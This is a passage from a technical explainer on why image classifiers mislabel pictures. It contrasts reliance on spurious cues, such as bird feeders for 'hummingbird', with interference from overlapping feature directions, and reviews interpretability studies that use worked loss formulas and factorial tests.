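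Both figures should be read with caution. In the five classes where cues did the most damage, 80% of the pictures with the strongest cues contained more than one labelled object, against 8% of those with the weakest, so many of the "errors" are reasonable answers to an ambiguous picture. The 63.8% is based on counting neurons, and Neuhaus and colleagues point out that with only 2,048 neurons for 1,000 classes, the same neuron can count as core for one class and spurious for another even when the pictures look different. Some of the apparent collisions could therefore come from neurons that respond to several unrelated features, which would make them more like interference.

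*SpurLens* (2025) measures the two errors separately in multimodal language models, which answer questions about pictures. One measure compares how well a model recognises an object with and without a cue, and the other uses pictures of different classes. On the first measure, the largest gap for the tench, a fish, ranged from 5 to 22 percentage points across five models, with cues such as reeds and fishing rods. For the indigo bunting, a small bird, no gap exceeded 7 points.

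### How common are these errors?

In *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet*, Peychev, Müller and colleagues (2024) sorted the errors of 962 classifiers by probable cause. They first removed answers that were correct for another object in the picture. For the best models, they attributed up to 15% of the remaining errors on artifacts (human-made objects) to spurious correlations, the second-largest category they identified for artifacts. The share was much smaller for animals and other organisms, where most errors were confusions between similar species.

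They detected spurious correlations using pairs of classes that occur together. They collected these pairs from ImageNet pictures with several labels, and dropped pairs whose classes looked alike or had co-occurred only once, which left 1,019. If a classifier's wrong answer formed one of these pairs with a class in the picture, they counted the error as a spurious correlation. For example, a classifier labelled a picture of a ski mask and mountains "ski", although no skis were visible.

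The rule misses several kinds of reliance. By design, it excludes cases where a classifier fails to recognise an object because the object's usual cue is absent. It also depends on ImageNet's labels, which do not include hummingbird feeders, so it would catch the bee on the feeder only if bees and hummingbirds had appeared together in other labelled pictures. The rule runs after the checks for less serious errors, so a mistake that also fits one of those categories goes there instead.

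The rule can also overcount, because two classes may often occur together without one having caused the network to predict the other. Peychev and colleagues compared their results with an expert panel's judgements on 378 errors of one large model. The experts attributed 52 errors (14%) to spurious correlations and the rule attributed 31 (8%), but only 7 errors were in both groups. Of the experts' 52, the automated method left 23 unexplained and put 22 in milder categories.

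Neither the experts nor the rule had a category for interference. An interference error would probably count as an unexplained failure, unless the wrong label formed one of the 1,019 pairs. The results therefore don't establish 15% as an upper limit on feature-reliance errors or the remaining errors as an estimate of interference.

A count based on ImageNet's test set is also likely to understate class extensions, because its photographs were chosen to show one of the 1,000 classes, while a deployed classifier may see many feeders without hummingbirds. Newer work has mostly collected misleading cues rather than estimated what share of all errors they cause. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025), for example, gathers 124 spurious correlations that affect vision-language models, such as the one between ski poles and skiing, which can lead a model to label a person walking with poles as skiing. *Large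 Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) still describes measuring spurious correlations in natural datasets as an open problem.

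## What makes the two kinds different inside the network?

When a feeder raises the score for "hummingbird" or a coral reef raises the score for "teapot", the effect passes through a connection from a feature to a class. If both connections have a strength of 0.6, the network does the same arithmetic in both cases, so you can't tell from the strength whether a connection was learned from a correlation or left over from crowding. Telling them apart requires checking how the connection affected the training loss.

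### Why training cannot set each connection separately

If the final layer's activation vector is a sum of feature directions, the score for class c is:

score of c = constant + Σ aᵢ (vᵢ · u), summed over all features i

As before, aᵢ and vᵢ are the strength and direction of feature i, and u is the list of weights that class c applies to the final layer's neurons. The dot product vᵢ · u is the connection from feature i to class c. Researchers call it a virtual weight because the network does not store it.

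Suppose ResNet-18 represents 5,000 features in its final layer. It then has 5 million connections from those features to its 1,000 classes, but only about 3.1 million numbers determine them, 512 for each feature and 512 for each class. Training therefore cannot set every connection independently. Adjusting a class's weights to strengthen its connection to one feature also changes its connections to every feature that overlaps with that one.

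### Two definitions of interference

In their 2025 note on interference weights, Olah and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic gave two ways to tell leftover connections from real ones.

The first compares each connection with an ideal, roughly the value it would have if the network didn't have to squeeze its features through a few dimensions:

observed connection = ideal connection + interference

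The second removes a connection and measures what happens to the loss:

effect of a connection = loss without it − loss with it

A positive effect means that the connection helps. A connection that makes no difference or raises the loss counts as interference.

The definitions can conflict. Suppose the observed connection is 0.6 and the ideal is 0.5. Then 0.1 of the connection is interference under the first definition, but the whole connection is real under the second if removing it raises the loss.

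Olah and colleagues compared the definitions in toy networks, where they knew which connections the network was supposed to learn. In one experiment, they trained a network to reproduce a random set of connections among 128 features while passing everything through 16 dimensions. Some interference weights were as strong as real ones, so a cutoff on strength could not separate them. They called their note very preliminary and asked readers to place low confidence in it.

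They also suggested, with several caveats, that interference weights would disappear if one gave every connection its own adjustable number and resumed training. A rewarded connection should survive the change. One caveat is that the enlarged network may also learn connections the original had no room for.

### A connection that never helps

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson applied the second definition to a network trained on real text. The one-layer network predicts the next token, a short piece of text, from a vocabulary of 4,096. All its features pass through 256 dimensions. Writing out every virtual weight between its tokens, positions, features and outputs turned 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million connections.

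The researchers scored connections on effectiveness and helpfulness. Effectiveness is how much a connection changes the network's predictions, for better or worse. Helpfulness is the average rise in the loss from removing the connection, as in the second definition above.

The main example is the word "ACETYLCHOLINE". After the token "IN", the network should predict "E". But the strongest direct connection from "IN" leads to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever this connection affects the output, it makes the prediction worse. It persists because other connections almost always outweigh it. Its effectiveness is about a thousandth of that of the most effective connections from the same token.

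Helpful and harmful connections occurred at every strength. One feature that responds to the ends of French words had its strongest connections to Arabic-script tokens, and these were ineffective or harmful. The strong connections between a Chinese-text feature and pieces of Chinese characters were helpful.

Effectiveness better distinguished helpful connections from harmful ones. The most effective connections were all helpful, and the top one was at least ten times as effective as any harmful connection. At moderate effectiveness, the two kinds were still mixed. Harmful connections were common but mostly weak. In a random sample of 7,765 connections, 47.6% were helpful on average, and the total benefit was about 13 times the total harm.

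This is good evidence that a trained network can contain strong connections that training never rewarded, but crowding may not have caused all of them. The network's loss was still falling when training stopped, so longer training might have removed some of the harmful connections.

### The same test for an image classifier

The second definition distinguishes the two errors in an image classifier by whether removing the connection behind the error raises the training loss. It does for a reliance error but not for an interference error. This criterion is a proposal based on toy networks and a language model, but the same mathematics applies to image classifiers because the last step of a language model is also a classifier, which chooses among tokens instead of labels.

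Turner, Wu and Batson derived an exact formula for connections that lead directly to an output. Let a be the strength of the feature in a picture, w the connection, and p the probability that the network gives to the connected class. Removing the connection changes the loss on that picture by:

ln(1 − p(1 − e^(−aw))) + aw, if the connected class is correct

ln(1 − p(1 − e^(−aw))), if it is not

The second expression is negative whenever a and w are positive. So a positive connection from a feature to a class that never occurs with it, such as the connection from "IN" to "utions", is always harmful.

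The table below applies the formula to two invented connections of strength 0.6, with features of strength 1. Losses are in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits).

| Connection | Picture | Probability of the connected class | Change in loss on removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water jet to "fireboat" | Fireboat with a jet | 50% | +0.344 |
| Water jet to "fireboat" | Fountain with a jet | 50% | −0.256 |
| Coral to "teapot" | Coral alone | 0.1% | −0.0005 |
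| Coral to "teapot" | Coral and an accordion | 50% | −0.256 |

With the earlier mix of 300 fireboat pictures and 100 fountain pictures, removing the first connection raises the loss by an average of 0.194 nats per picture with a jet. The connection therefore helps on average, so labelling a fountain "fireboat" is a reliance error. The second connection never helps. If an accordion appears in one coral picture in 10,000, removing the connection lowers the loss by only about 0.0005 nats per coral picture, so training does little to correct it. The two wrong labels look identical in the table, with the same connection strength, probability and loss.

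If jets appeared in 400 of ImageNet's 1.28 million training pictures, the first connection's average effect over the whole set would be only about 0.00006 nats per picture. A fixed cutoff could exclude the connection as irrelevant simply because jets are rare, so it is better to average over the pictures in which the feature is active.

### What researchers have measured in vision networks

No published study appears to have measured how individual connections in an image classifier affect training loss. For connections into the final scores, this would take fairly little compute, because a researcher with a dictionary of features could apply the formula above in one pass through the training set. The result would depend on how good the dictionary is.

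In the closest work, *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, Chen, Li and Peng (2026) studied three vision transformers: CLIP, which learned from captioned pictures; DINO, which learned from unlabeled pictures; and a standard ImageNet classifier. They used a relative of the sparse autoencoder that reproduces the computations of a network's layers with few active features. The connections between these features can be read from its weights.

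Strong connections also appeared between features that were rarely active together, which the researchers attributed to interference. They therefore multiplied each connection's strength by how often both of its features were active. To test this score, they took 50 ImageNet classes, replaced the ten highest-scoring features for each class with their average values, and measured accuracy:

| Features removed for each class | CLIP | DINO | ImageNet classifier |
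|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 76% | 70% |
| Ten at random | 66% | 73% | 66% |
| Top ten by strength alone | 48% | 67% | 60% |
| Top ten by joint activity alone | 50% | 72% | 62% |
| Top ten by strength × joint activity | 22% | 62% | 44% |

As in the language model, strength alone was a poor guide to which connections mattered.

Chen and colleagues then used the connections to search for spurious cues automatically. They looked for features that were strongly connected to a class but seldom active in a broad collection of pictures of that class. They found bird feeders for "hummingbird" and graffiti for "freight car", cues that Neuhaus and colleagues had found by hand.

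However, we would also expect interference to produce strong connections between features that seldom occur together. Weighting by joint activity reduces this ambiguity but does not remove it, because it does not show whether the connection lowered the loss. The training pictures settle the question for the feeder, since feeders appear in many hummingbird pictures and in no pictures of other classes. Without such evidence from the training pictures, a feature that the search flagged could belong to either kind.

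Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, examined seven ImageNet classes with reported spurious cues. For each class, they removed one internal feature corresponding to a known cue, such as graffiti for "freight car". The network's score on Neuhaus and colleagues' test for such cues rose from 0.854 to 0.904, while its ImageNet accuracy fell only from 84.9% to 84.8%.

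The connections may still have been useful in training despite that small drop. The researchers measured test accuracy, which changes only when the top label changes, whereas training loss also depends on confidence. Only seven of the 1,000 classes had a targeted cue. Still, the small drop suggests that a network can rely heavily on a cue that contributes little to its average performance, so the benefit of a reliance connection may be hard to detect.

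*Exploring Superposition and Interference in State-of-the-Art Low-Parameter Vision Models* (2025) measures overlap directly, scoring pairs of features from 0 for perpendicular directions to 1 for complete overlap. It also argues that suppressing interference completely would harm performance. A high overlap score alone therefore doesn't show that a connection is harmful.

### Connections that help on some pictures and hurt on others

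Almost every reliance connection helps on some images and hurts on others. In the table above, the jet helps with fireboats and hurts with fountains. Turner, Wu and Batson found that a single connection in their language model typically helped on some tokens and hurt on others. They needed up to a billion tokens to determine whether a connection helped on average.

Chen and colleagues give an example from image classification. They trained a simple classifier on CLIP's features to separate land birds from water birds, using training data in which most birds appeared against a matching background. They then removed a group of features that seemed to represent the background. Accuracy on water birds against land rose from 48% to 71%, while accuracy on land birds against land fell from 98% to 95%, so the same features had helped when the background matched the bird and hurt when it didn't.

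The loss criterion handles such cases by averaging over the training data, so it classifies connections rather than individual mistakes. The jet's connection is harmful in every fountain picture, but the error still counts as reliance because the connection reduced the average loss in training.

Second, whether a connection is labeled helpful or harmful depends on the mix of training pictures. With the probabilities in the table, the jet's connection helps on average if more than about 43% of the pictures with jets show fireboats. If fountains outnumbered fireboats by three to one, removing the same connection would lower the loss by about 0.106 nats per picture. Near the 43% mark, a few extra fountains would change the label from "helpful" to "harmful" even if the network stayed the same. Such connections are better described as borderline than assigned to either kind.

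An error can also involve several connections. An accordion might have a slightly helpful connection to "teapot", perhaps because both sometimes appear in antique shops, while coral has a purely harmful one. If it takes both connections to produce the wrong label, the error has a mixed cause.

Testing connections one at a time may miss such combinations. In *Matryoshka attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) point out that the effects of a network's parts may not simply add up, so a complete account would require testing every subset of them. For 20 connections, that is more than a million tests. Their method avoids this by learning a single order of importance for all the parts, but they tested it on language models.

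### Overlap that training rewards

The useful overlap that Prieto and colleagues found between words such as "December" and "Christmas" is another hard case for the criterion.

Their Bag-of-Words Superposition (BOWS) test divides Wikipedia text into passages and records which of 10,000 common words each passage contains. A small network is trained to compress this list into fewer dimensions and reconstruct it, as in the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues. But words in real text occur together in patterns, unlike the mostly independent features of the earlier experiments.

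When two words often occur together, the network can give them overlapping directions and use one as evidence for the other. Suppose that "Christmas" alone produces a reading of only 0.5, where 1 would be correct, and that "December" adds 0.3. If a passage contains both words, the squared error for "Christmas" falls from 0.25 to 0.04. If it contains only "December", the error rises from 0 to 0.09. The overlap therefore lowers the loss if more than 30% of the passages with "December" also contain "Christmas".

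These numbers are invented, but Prieto and colleagues measured the same effect with the word "Beatles". Their network reconstructed it very poorly when it was the only word in the input. In real passages, the network's reconstruction accounted for more than half of the variation in whether the word was present. Other words improved the reconstruction in 81% of the test passages that contained "Beatles". In similar passages without the word, a negative bias and the ReLU suppressed the false signal.

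Networks use this arrangement partly because it keeps weights small. Many networks are trained with weight decay, which penalizes large weights. Filtering out interference requires each feature direction to have a length of about 1, so the squared lengths for 10,000 words add up to about 10,000. If the words' correlations let the network reconstruct them from 1,000 shared patterns, the total can be about 1,000. Accordingly, constructive overlap was more common with weight decay or very few dimensions.

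The connection from "December" to "Christmas" is classified in opposite ways under the two definitions of interference. The network's task is to copy each word, so this connection would ideally be zero, and under the first definition all of it is interference. Under the second definition, the connection is real because it lowers the loss.

The second answer is more useful for classifying errors. If the network outputs "Christmas" for a passage about a December election, it has relied on a correlation that usually holds, as a classifier does when it labels a feeder "hummingbird". The correlation can also weaken in new text. If only 10% of passages with "December" mentioned Christmas, the connection in the example would raise the average error by 0.06.

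Such an error is therefore a reliance error that works through overlap. The same may happen in image classifiers, where the features for water jets and fireboats could share part of a direction because they often occur together. Nobody seems to have tested this on photographs. If it does happen, a researcher who finds two overlapping directions behind an error will still need to know whether the overlap lowered the loss.

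### Background features that do not predict the label

Feature contamination is a harder case. In *Feature Contamination*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) proved that a network can learn background features that are uncorrelated with the label, and that these features can cause it to fail on new data.

The mathematical model has two equally common classes and two groups of features. Core features always indicate the correct class. Background features vary independently of the class, with strengths between 0 and 1 in training. The features' directions are all perpendicular to each other, and the core features are enough to classify every example. The network has one hidden layer of ReLU neurons and learns in the usual way.

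The proof starts from the fact that, after enough training, a sizeable share of neurons specialise in one class, meaning they are active on nearly all of its examples and almost none of the other class's. A neuron learns only from examples on which it is active. If a neuron specialises in birds, every bird picture strengthens its response to both the bird and the background. Pictures of the other class would normally cancel the background's effect, but the neuron is inactive on them, so it does not learn from them.

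For a background feature with an average strength of 0.5, the push from the neuron's own class is proportional to 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, because half of the examples belong to that class. The opposite push from the other class is also 0.25 if the neuron is equally active on that class, but zero if it is inactive there. Zhang and colleagues proved that background features therefore build up in the neurons' weights, and that the effect almost disappears without the ReLUs because the two pushes then cancel.

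A simplified example with two neurons shows how this can lower the training loss even though the background carries no information about the class. Let c be the core feature, positive for class 1 and negative for class 2, and let b be the background:

- neuron 1 = ReLU(c + 0.5b)
- neuron 2 = ReLU(−c + 0.5b)

The network chooses the class whose neuron is more active. For a class 1 example with c = 0.6 and b = 0.6, neuron 1 gives 0.9 and neuron 2 gives 0, so the network is right by a margin of 0.9. Without the background, the margin would be 0.6. For class 2 the result is the mirror image. The background amplifies whichever neuron the core feature has already activated, without favouring either class. The loss in the proof falls as the margin grows, up to a margin of 1, so removing the background's connections would raise the loss on this example from 0.1 to 0.4.

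The problem appears when the background changes. In the model, the background features take values between −1 and 0 in the new data. With c = 0.4 and b = −1, both neurons give zero, so the network has no basis for choosing a class even though the core feature is present. Zhang and colleagues proved that as the number of features grows, the training loss approaches zero while the loss on the new data stays large. An absent background would be less damaging; in the example, it would reduce the margin without changing the answer.

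Their experiments give some evidence that the same process occurs in larger networks. In one, they added red pixels around the small photographs in CIFAR-10, a standard dataset, with no relation to the labels. After a ResNet was trained on these pictures, visualisations of its internal features differed clearly in colour from those of a network trained on the originals. This suggests that the network learned the irrelevant colour, but it does not show that the colour caused the network to mislabel images.

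In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained new networks to copy the internal representations of CLIP and other networks that perform well on unfamiliar pictures. The copies performed about as well as the originals on familiar data. But on unfamiliar versions of ImageNet, they closed only about half of the gap in robustness between ordinary networks and the originals. Zhang and colleagues argue that spurious correlations cannot explain this, because the copies and the originals should share them. The result makes contamination a plausible cause but does not rule out others, since a copy that matches the original on one set of pictures could differ on other pictures for many reasons.

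Feature contamination is best treated as a third kind of error. It differs from interference as defined here because training rewards the connection, and from reliance on a misleading cue because the background was no more common in one class than in the other. The loss criterion alone would group it with reliance, so separating the two also requires checking whether the feature predicts the class in the training data.

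Contamination can also be mistaken for superposition, because both produce neurons that respond to unrelated things. But the proof shows that contamination can occur even when the features are perpendicular and the network has plenty of room for them. A wider layer should therefore reduce errors caused by superposition but leave contamination in place.

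## Does the error need several features at once?

Measuring how a connection affects the training loss requires the network's weights and its training pictures. A simpler test needs only new pictures and the network's labels for them. If the accordion and the coral cause the teapot error together, removing either one from the picture should get rid of the wrong label.

A factorial experiment is a standard way to study two possible causes at once. It uses four versions of a picture that are identical except that one has neither feature, one has only feature A, one has only feature B, and one has both. The researcher records a 1 when the network returns the wrong label being studied and a 0 when it returns anything else.

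For the teapot error, the results in that order would be 0, 0, 0, 1. For the bee on the feeder, let A be the feeder and B the bee. An empty feeder is enough to produce "hummingbird", so the results should be 0, 1, 0, 1. Either kind of error can produce either pattern, so 0, 0, 0, 1 is not proof of interference, nor is 0, 1, 0, 1 proof of reliance on A.

### How both kinds of error produce both patterns

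Define the lead as the score of the wrong class minus the score of the right one. The network makes the error whenever the lead is above zero. In this invented example, the lead is −1 when neither feature is present:

| Added to the lead by A and B | Neither | A only | B only | Both | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.6 | −1 | −0.4 | −0.4 | 0.2 | 0, 0, 0, 1 |
| 1.2 and 0.1 | −1 | 0.2 | −0.9 | 0.3 | 0, 1, 0, 1 |

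The table would be the same wherever the connections came from. The two effects of 0.6 could come from accidental overlaps or from two weak cues that training rewarded. The effect of 1.2 could come from a strong cue like the feeder, or from a single accidental overlap large enough to change the label on its own.

The usual measure of whether two causes depend on each other is the interaction:

interaction = both − A only − B only + neither

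For the leads in the top row, this is 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.4 − 1 = 0, so the effects of A and B add up. For the labels in the same row, it is 1. The error needs both features only because the network picks the class with the highest score, and both features are needed to move the lead past zero.

Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, analyses a linear model in which learned cues combine this way. In one version, a feature that agrees with the label in a share p of the training pictures gets a weight of ln(p / (1 − p)). The total is the sum of the weights of features that point to the right class, minus the weights of those that point to the wrong class. Suppose the core feature is right 95% of the time, which gives it a weight of 2.94, and two cues are each right 90% of the time, for a weight of 2.20 each. If one cue points to the wrong class, the other cancels it, and the total of 2.94 still favours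 the right class. If both cues point to the wrong class, the total is 2.94 − 4.39 = −1.45, and the model makes an error. The error therefore needs both cues at once (the pattern 0, 0, 0, 1), even though training rewarded each of them.

Image classifiers can also learn two misleading cues at once. UrbanCars is a set of car pictures with two such cues, the background and an accompanying object, which researchers can vary independently. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) cancelled the influence of the background and then of the object inside a classifier trained on UrbanCars. Accuracy on its worst group of pictures rose from 47.7% to 80.1%, which suggests that reliance on the two cues caused many of the errors in that group. The increase does not show how many of those errors needed both cues.

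Because learned cues can add up, the pattern 0, 0, 0, 1 is only weak evidence of interference. The pattern 0, 1, 0, 1, where A causes the error by itself, may be better evidence of reliance, at least if A was common in training. An accidental overlap that let A cause the error alone would have done so in most training pictures with A, and training corrects frequent mistakes much more strongly than rare ones. If the error is still there after training, it therefore probably comes from a connection that helped the classifier on other training pictures. This argument does not apply if A was rare or absent in training. It is also a deduction, since nobody seems to have measured how often strong accidental overlaps remain in an image classifier after training.

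### What the test does measure

The test shows whether a feature is enough to cause the error in a particular picture, and whether removing it prevents the error. This is useful even if the developer doesn't know why the error happens, because checking features one at a time will miss an error that needs two.

Alavi had this problem with an automatic search for misleading cues. In one version of the linear model, two cues can together override the core feature even though changing either one alone never changes a label. A search that stops when no single edit changes a label can therefore stop too early, and Alavi observed this in networks trained to tell cats from dogs in pictures with four artificial cues. Alavi recommends ranking edits by how much they change the scores instead, which can reveal a cue's influence before any label changes.

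Recording scores also shows where a change in the lead comes from. In the earlier three-feature example, a picture of the accordion alone has a projection of 1 for the accordion and 0.3 for the teapot. Adding coral changes these to 0.18 and 0.6. The teapot's lead rises by 1.12, of which 0.82 comes from the accordion's fall and only 0.3 from the teapot's rise. If coral were just a cue for teapots, only the teapot's score should have changed. In a real network, however, a fall in the accordion's score would not prove interference, because training can also reward a connection that makes coral count against accordions.

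Non-additive scores do not prove interference either. Interference can cause them if the overlap occurs in an earlier layer, because the ReLU can remove the small effect of each feature alone but let through part of their sum, as it does for the teapot in the same example. But training also rewards networks for learning detectors for combinations, such as the windows, crane and water that make up a fireboat, and a detector of that kind would make the scores non-additive too.

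The test also requires many more pictures when an error needs more than two features. If it takes five small overlaps to change a label, every test of two of those features on an otherwise empty picture will give 0, 0, 0, 0. Testing every combination of ten features would take 1,024 versions of each picture.

### Does overlap predict which combinations fail?

If interference causes errors, a model should fail more often on combinations of features whose directions overlap more. *Adversarial Concept Search* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this prediction in language models. Its goal was to find difficult combinations of concepts without trying each one.

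Their method estimates a direction for each concept from the network's activations on text that contains it. For a combination with n directions, a₁ to aₙ, it calculates:

interference score = the largest value, over all i, of (1/n) Σ |cos(aᵢ, aⱼ)|, summed over all j

Here cos(aᵢ, aⱼ) is the overlap between two directions, defined earlier, and the vertical bars remove its sign. For combinations of two directions, ranking by this score is the same as ranking by the size of the overlap.

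The researchers began with small networks that translated artificial commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. They trained 24 networks, one for each combination of four sizes and six levels of coverage of the possible commands, with a single random seed each. Of these, 21 were less likely to translate a command correctly when its interference score was higher, but the correlations were weak (−0.28 at the strongest). The other three were at least 99.5% accurate, so they had few errors to predict.

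They then tested Llama-3.2-3B, a language model, on two-step questions, such as the birth year of the author of *1984*. They kept only questions for which the model could answer each step separately, so any remaining error resembled the pattern 0, 0, 0, 1, with the model failing only on the combination. Higher interference scores again went with more errors. The correlation between the score and a correct answer was −0.21, which explains about 4% of the variation between questions. The correlation strengthened to −0.86 when they grouped questions with similar scores and used each group's average accuracy, because averaging hides most of the differences between individual questions.

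The result depended on a correction. Prompts of the same type share a large component in their activations, which can hide the overlap between the concepts themselves. To remove it, Lu and colleagues grouped similar prompts by looking at plots and subtracted each group's average activation. Without this step, the correlation was +0.18, so higher interference appeared to go with fewer errors. Within separate groups, however, the expected trend appeared even without the correction, which makes it less likely that the correction created it.

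In another experiment, the model had to recall facts in ten languages. The researchers compared the direction of each fact, taken from the English question, with a set of directions for the other language. The correlations between interference and correct answers ranged from −0.08 for Chinese to −0.29 for Dutch. They also tested how well the interference score ranked failures ahead of successes. The ranking scored 0.42 in Dutch, compared with 0.22 for a random order. In Korean, where the model failed on most questions, it scored 0.77, compared with 0.71 for a random order.

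This is evidence that overlap helps predict failures, but not that it causes them. Concepts with similar meanings may have similar directions and also be harder to combine for some other reason. The score also doesn't indicate which wrong answer the overlap would favour. In the teapot example, it would include the large overlap between accordions and coral and leave out their overlaps with teapots, so it might predict that the network will fail to recognise the two objects, but not that it will return "teapot".

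The evidence from vision networks is thinner. In *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?*, Vaithinathan Aravindan, Jha and Kulkarni (2025) examined CLIP's image encoder using 500 artificial pictures, each containing one to five coloured shapes. The 16 features were five shapes, six colours and five positions. Some neurons responded to several of these features, and one responded to circles, squares and the colour pink.

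Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues used the 1,000 most selective neurons to calculate a superposition measure for every pair of features. They compared it with the distance between the two features in CLIP's output and with how often a picture's output was closest to the average for the wrong feature. Pairs with a higher measure tended to be closer together and easier to confuse, but the researchers call the correlation weak and say it needs further investigation.

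The measure is also flawed because it counts neurons that respond to only one of the two features. It adds up the shares of each neuron's response that go to the two features, so a neuron that responds only to circles adds as much to the score for circles and squares as a neuron that responds equally to both. A pair can therefore get a high score because each feature has many neurons of its own. This makes the weak correlation little evidence about whether overlap causes errors in CLIP.

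Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) prove in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* that, under standard training, a network can handle unseen combinations of concepts only if its representation is a sum of one component per concept, with the components for different concepts perpendicular. They found that this structure was partly present in the vision models CLIP, DINO and SigLIP, and that performance on unseen combinations was better where the structure was stronger. This fits the idea that overlap harms performance on combinations, but the evidence is correlational, and they did not trace individual errors to individual overlaps.

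### A bottleneck that turns a 3 and a 0 into a 5

The most direct demonstration of interference in an image classifier comes from a very small network that Wilkinson and Anley trained on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, in *A Preliminary Investigation Into Interpretable Adversarial Attacks Through Feature Interference in Superposition*. The network detects up to 128 features and then splits into two branches. One branch passes the features directly to the final layer. The other compresses them to two dimensions and reconstructs them before passing them to the same layer. On ordinary test images, the compressed branch was only slightly less accurate, at 94.3% compared with 95.8% for the direct branch.

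In the two-dimensional space, the directions for features of 5 lay between those for features of 3 and 0, so the researchers predicted that a picture containing features of both 3 and 0 would look like a 5 after the bottleneck. They drew a 3 and a 0 together by hand, using only black and white pixels. The drawing activated one feature associated with 0 and two associated with 3, and no others. After the bottleneck, the features for 5 became active and the network returned "5". In the direct branch, the same drawing produced a positive score for "3".

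The two branches differ only in the bottleneck, so comparing them supports a causal claim that the factorial test alone could not. Each training picture contained one digit, so little in training would have corrected errors on the combination of 3 and 0.

The demonstration is very different from classifying ordinary photographs. Its network has two dimensions for ten classes, which is far more crowded than ResNet-18's 512 dimensions for 1,000 classes. The drawing also has no single correct label, so "5" is a strange answer but not an error in the usual sense. A complete factorial test would include the same 3 and the same 0 drawn separately. The network would probably label these correctly, given its accuracy on normal digits.

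### Adding or changing part of a photograph

Several experiments have edited realistic pictures, although none of them ran the full test with all four versions.

The baseball on the grey whale is one of several cut-and-paste experiments in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*. In another, the researchers noticed that InceptionV1 distinguished "scuba diver" from "snorkel" partly through a detector for round, shiny, metallic objects, which also contributed strongly to "steam locomotive". They concluded that the network was using its locomotive detectors to recognise air tanks. In a third, they added noodles to a frying pan to make the network return "wok". They suspected ordinary reliance in this case, because the training set probably contained more woks with noodles than frying pans with noodles.

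They then tested ten such patches on 1,000 training pictures from each relevant class. The patches changed the label to the intended one in about two out of five pictures, or about half when the researchers chose the best corner and size. A patch might work simply by covering the original object, so they compared each one with a patch of random noise.

These experiments show that adding a particular object can cause a particular error, but they don't test the added object without the original one. If a small baseball on plain sand also produced "great white shark", the error would not need the whale. It probably does need it, because a whale already looks much more like a shark than sand does. Grey skin and open water are real evidence for sharks, so the whale's contribution may come from connections that training rewarded, while the baseball's may come from an accidental overlap. The error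 would then have a mixed cause. Testing all four combinations, with and without each object, could confirm that both objects matter, but it would not show where either connection came from.

Metzen, Hutmacher and colleagues (2023), in *Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups*, searched for errors that depend on unusual combinations of attributes. They used an image generator to make pictures of minivans that varied in viewpoint, size, colour, weather and background. They tested 1,230 of the 18,720 possible combinations, generating 16 pictures of each. They chose the 1,230 so that every combination of values for any three attributes appeared at least once.

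One of the strongest errors involved a rear view of a small orange minivan in front of a snowy forest. A vision transformer still recognised the minivan when any one attribute of an ordinary picture was changed, but it labelled 300 out of 1,000 pictures "snowplow" when all the attributes were changed together. The classifiers also labelled 6 to 8 of 16 matching real photographs "snowplow", so the error was not just a flaw in the generated pictures.

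Metzen and colleagues suggest a possible explanation for this error that is simpler than interference. Snowplows are more often orange than minivans are and appear more often in front of snowy forests, and a view from behind hides the missing plow. Each attribute would then be a weak cue that training rewarded, as in the top row of the table of leads. One could check this by counting colours and backgrounds in the training pictures of both classes.

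They also found that explaining most of the variation in the probability of "snowplow" required at least three attributes together. Attributes can seem to matter only in combination even when their effects on the class scores add up, so this finding does not show that they interact inside the network. Suppose that only two classes matter, that the score for "snowplow" starts 6 below the other class's, and that each of three attributes raises it by 2. The probability of "snowplow" is then 0.2% with none of the attributes, 1.8% with one, 12% with two and 50% with all three.

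A search like this can find errors of either kind, including ones that no single change would expose. However, it is limited to the attributes someone chooses beforehand. The list for the minivans contained things that could plausibly matter, but features that interfere with one another may have nothing obvious in common. For example, someone searching for errors on coral reefs would be unlikely to include an accordion.

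In *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models*, Chen, Weissl and Stocco (2026) instead choose features based on the classifier's responses. Their tool, Detect, uses an image generator whose internal settings control properties such as lighting or eyebrow shape. It finds the settings that most affect a classifier's score, changes them one at a time, and records the changes that lower the score by at least 40%. A second model then classifies each recorded change as relevant or irrelevant to the task, and Detect labels the feature as spurious if the change is irrelevant.

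The researchers used it on two classifiers that recognise glasses in pictures of faces, both more than 99% accurate. For a ResNet-50, 65% of the influential settings were relevant to glasses, compared with 41% for a vision transformer whose main layers had not been retrained for the task. The ResNet-50 responded to details such as eyebrow height and clothing, while the transformer responded more to face width and lighting.

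Changing one feature at a time can reveal a feature that alters the score on its own, as a strong cue would be expected to do. However, the tool labels a feature spurious if it is irrelevant to the task, whether or not training rewarded it, so an accidental overlap between eyebrows and glasses would also count. The settings are also not perfectly separate, so changing one may slightly alter something else in the picture.

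Changing one feature at a time also cannot show whether its effect depends on another feature. Every starting picture contains many other features, and a raised eyebrow might lower the score only in combination with one of them. If the effect recurs in many different faces, it probably does not depend on a particular feature. To find effects that depend on a combination, the tool would have to change two features separately and then together. Testing the 20 most influential settings this way would mean 190 pairs for each starting picture, which is practical, but it could still miss pairs of features that have little effect on their own.

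## Does the error recur across images and across separately trained models?

A trained classifier normally gives the same picture the same label every time, so running it again on a mislabelled photograph doesn't help identify the cause. A useful test is whether the error recurs on new pictures with the same content, or in a second network trained in the same way. An error can recur in one of these tests but not the other.

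### How often the same combination appears

If accordions and coral each appear in one picture in 200, independently of each other, they appear together in one picture in 40,000. A test set of 50,000 pictures would then contain 1.25 such pictures on average, so someone who notices the teapot error may have no second picture to check it with.

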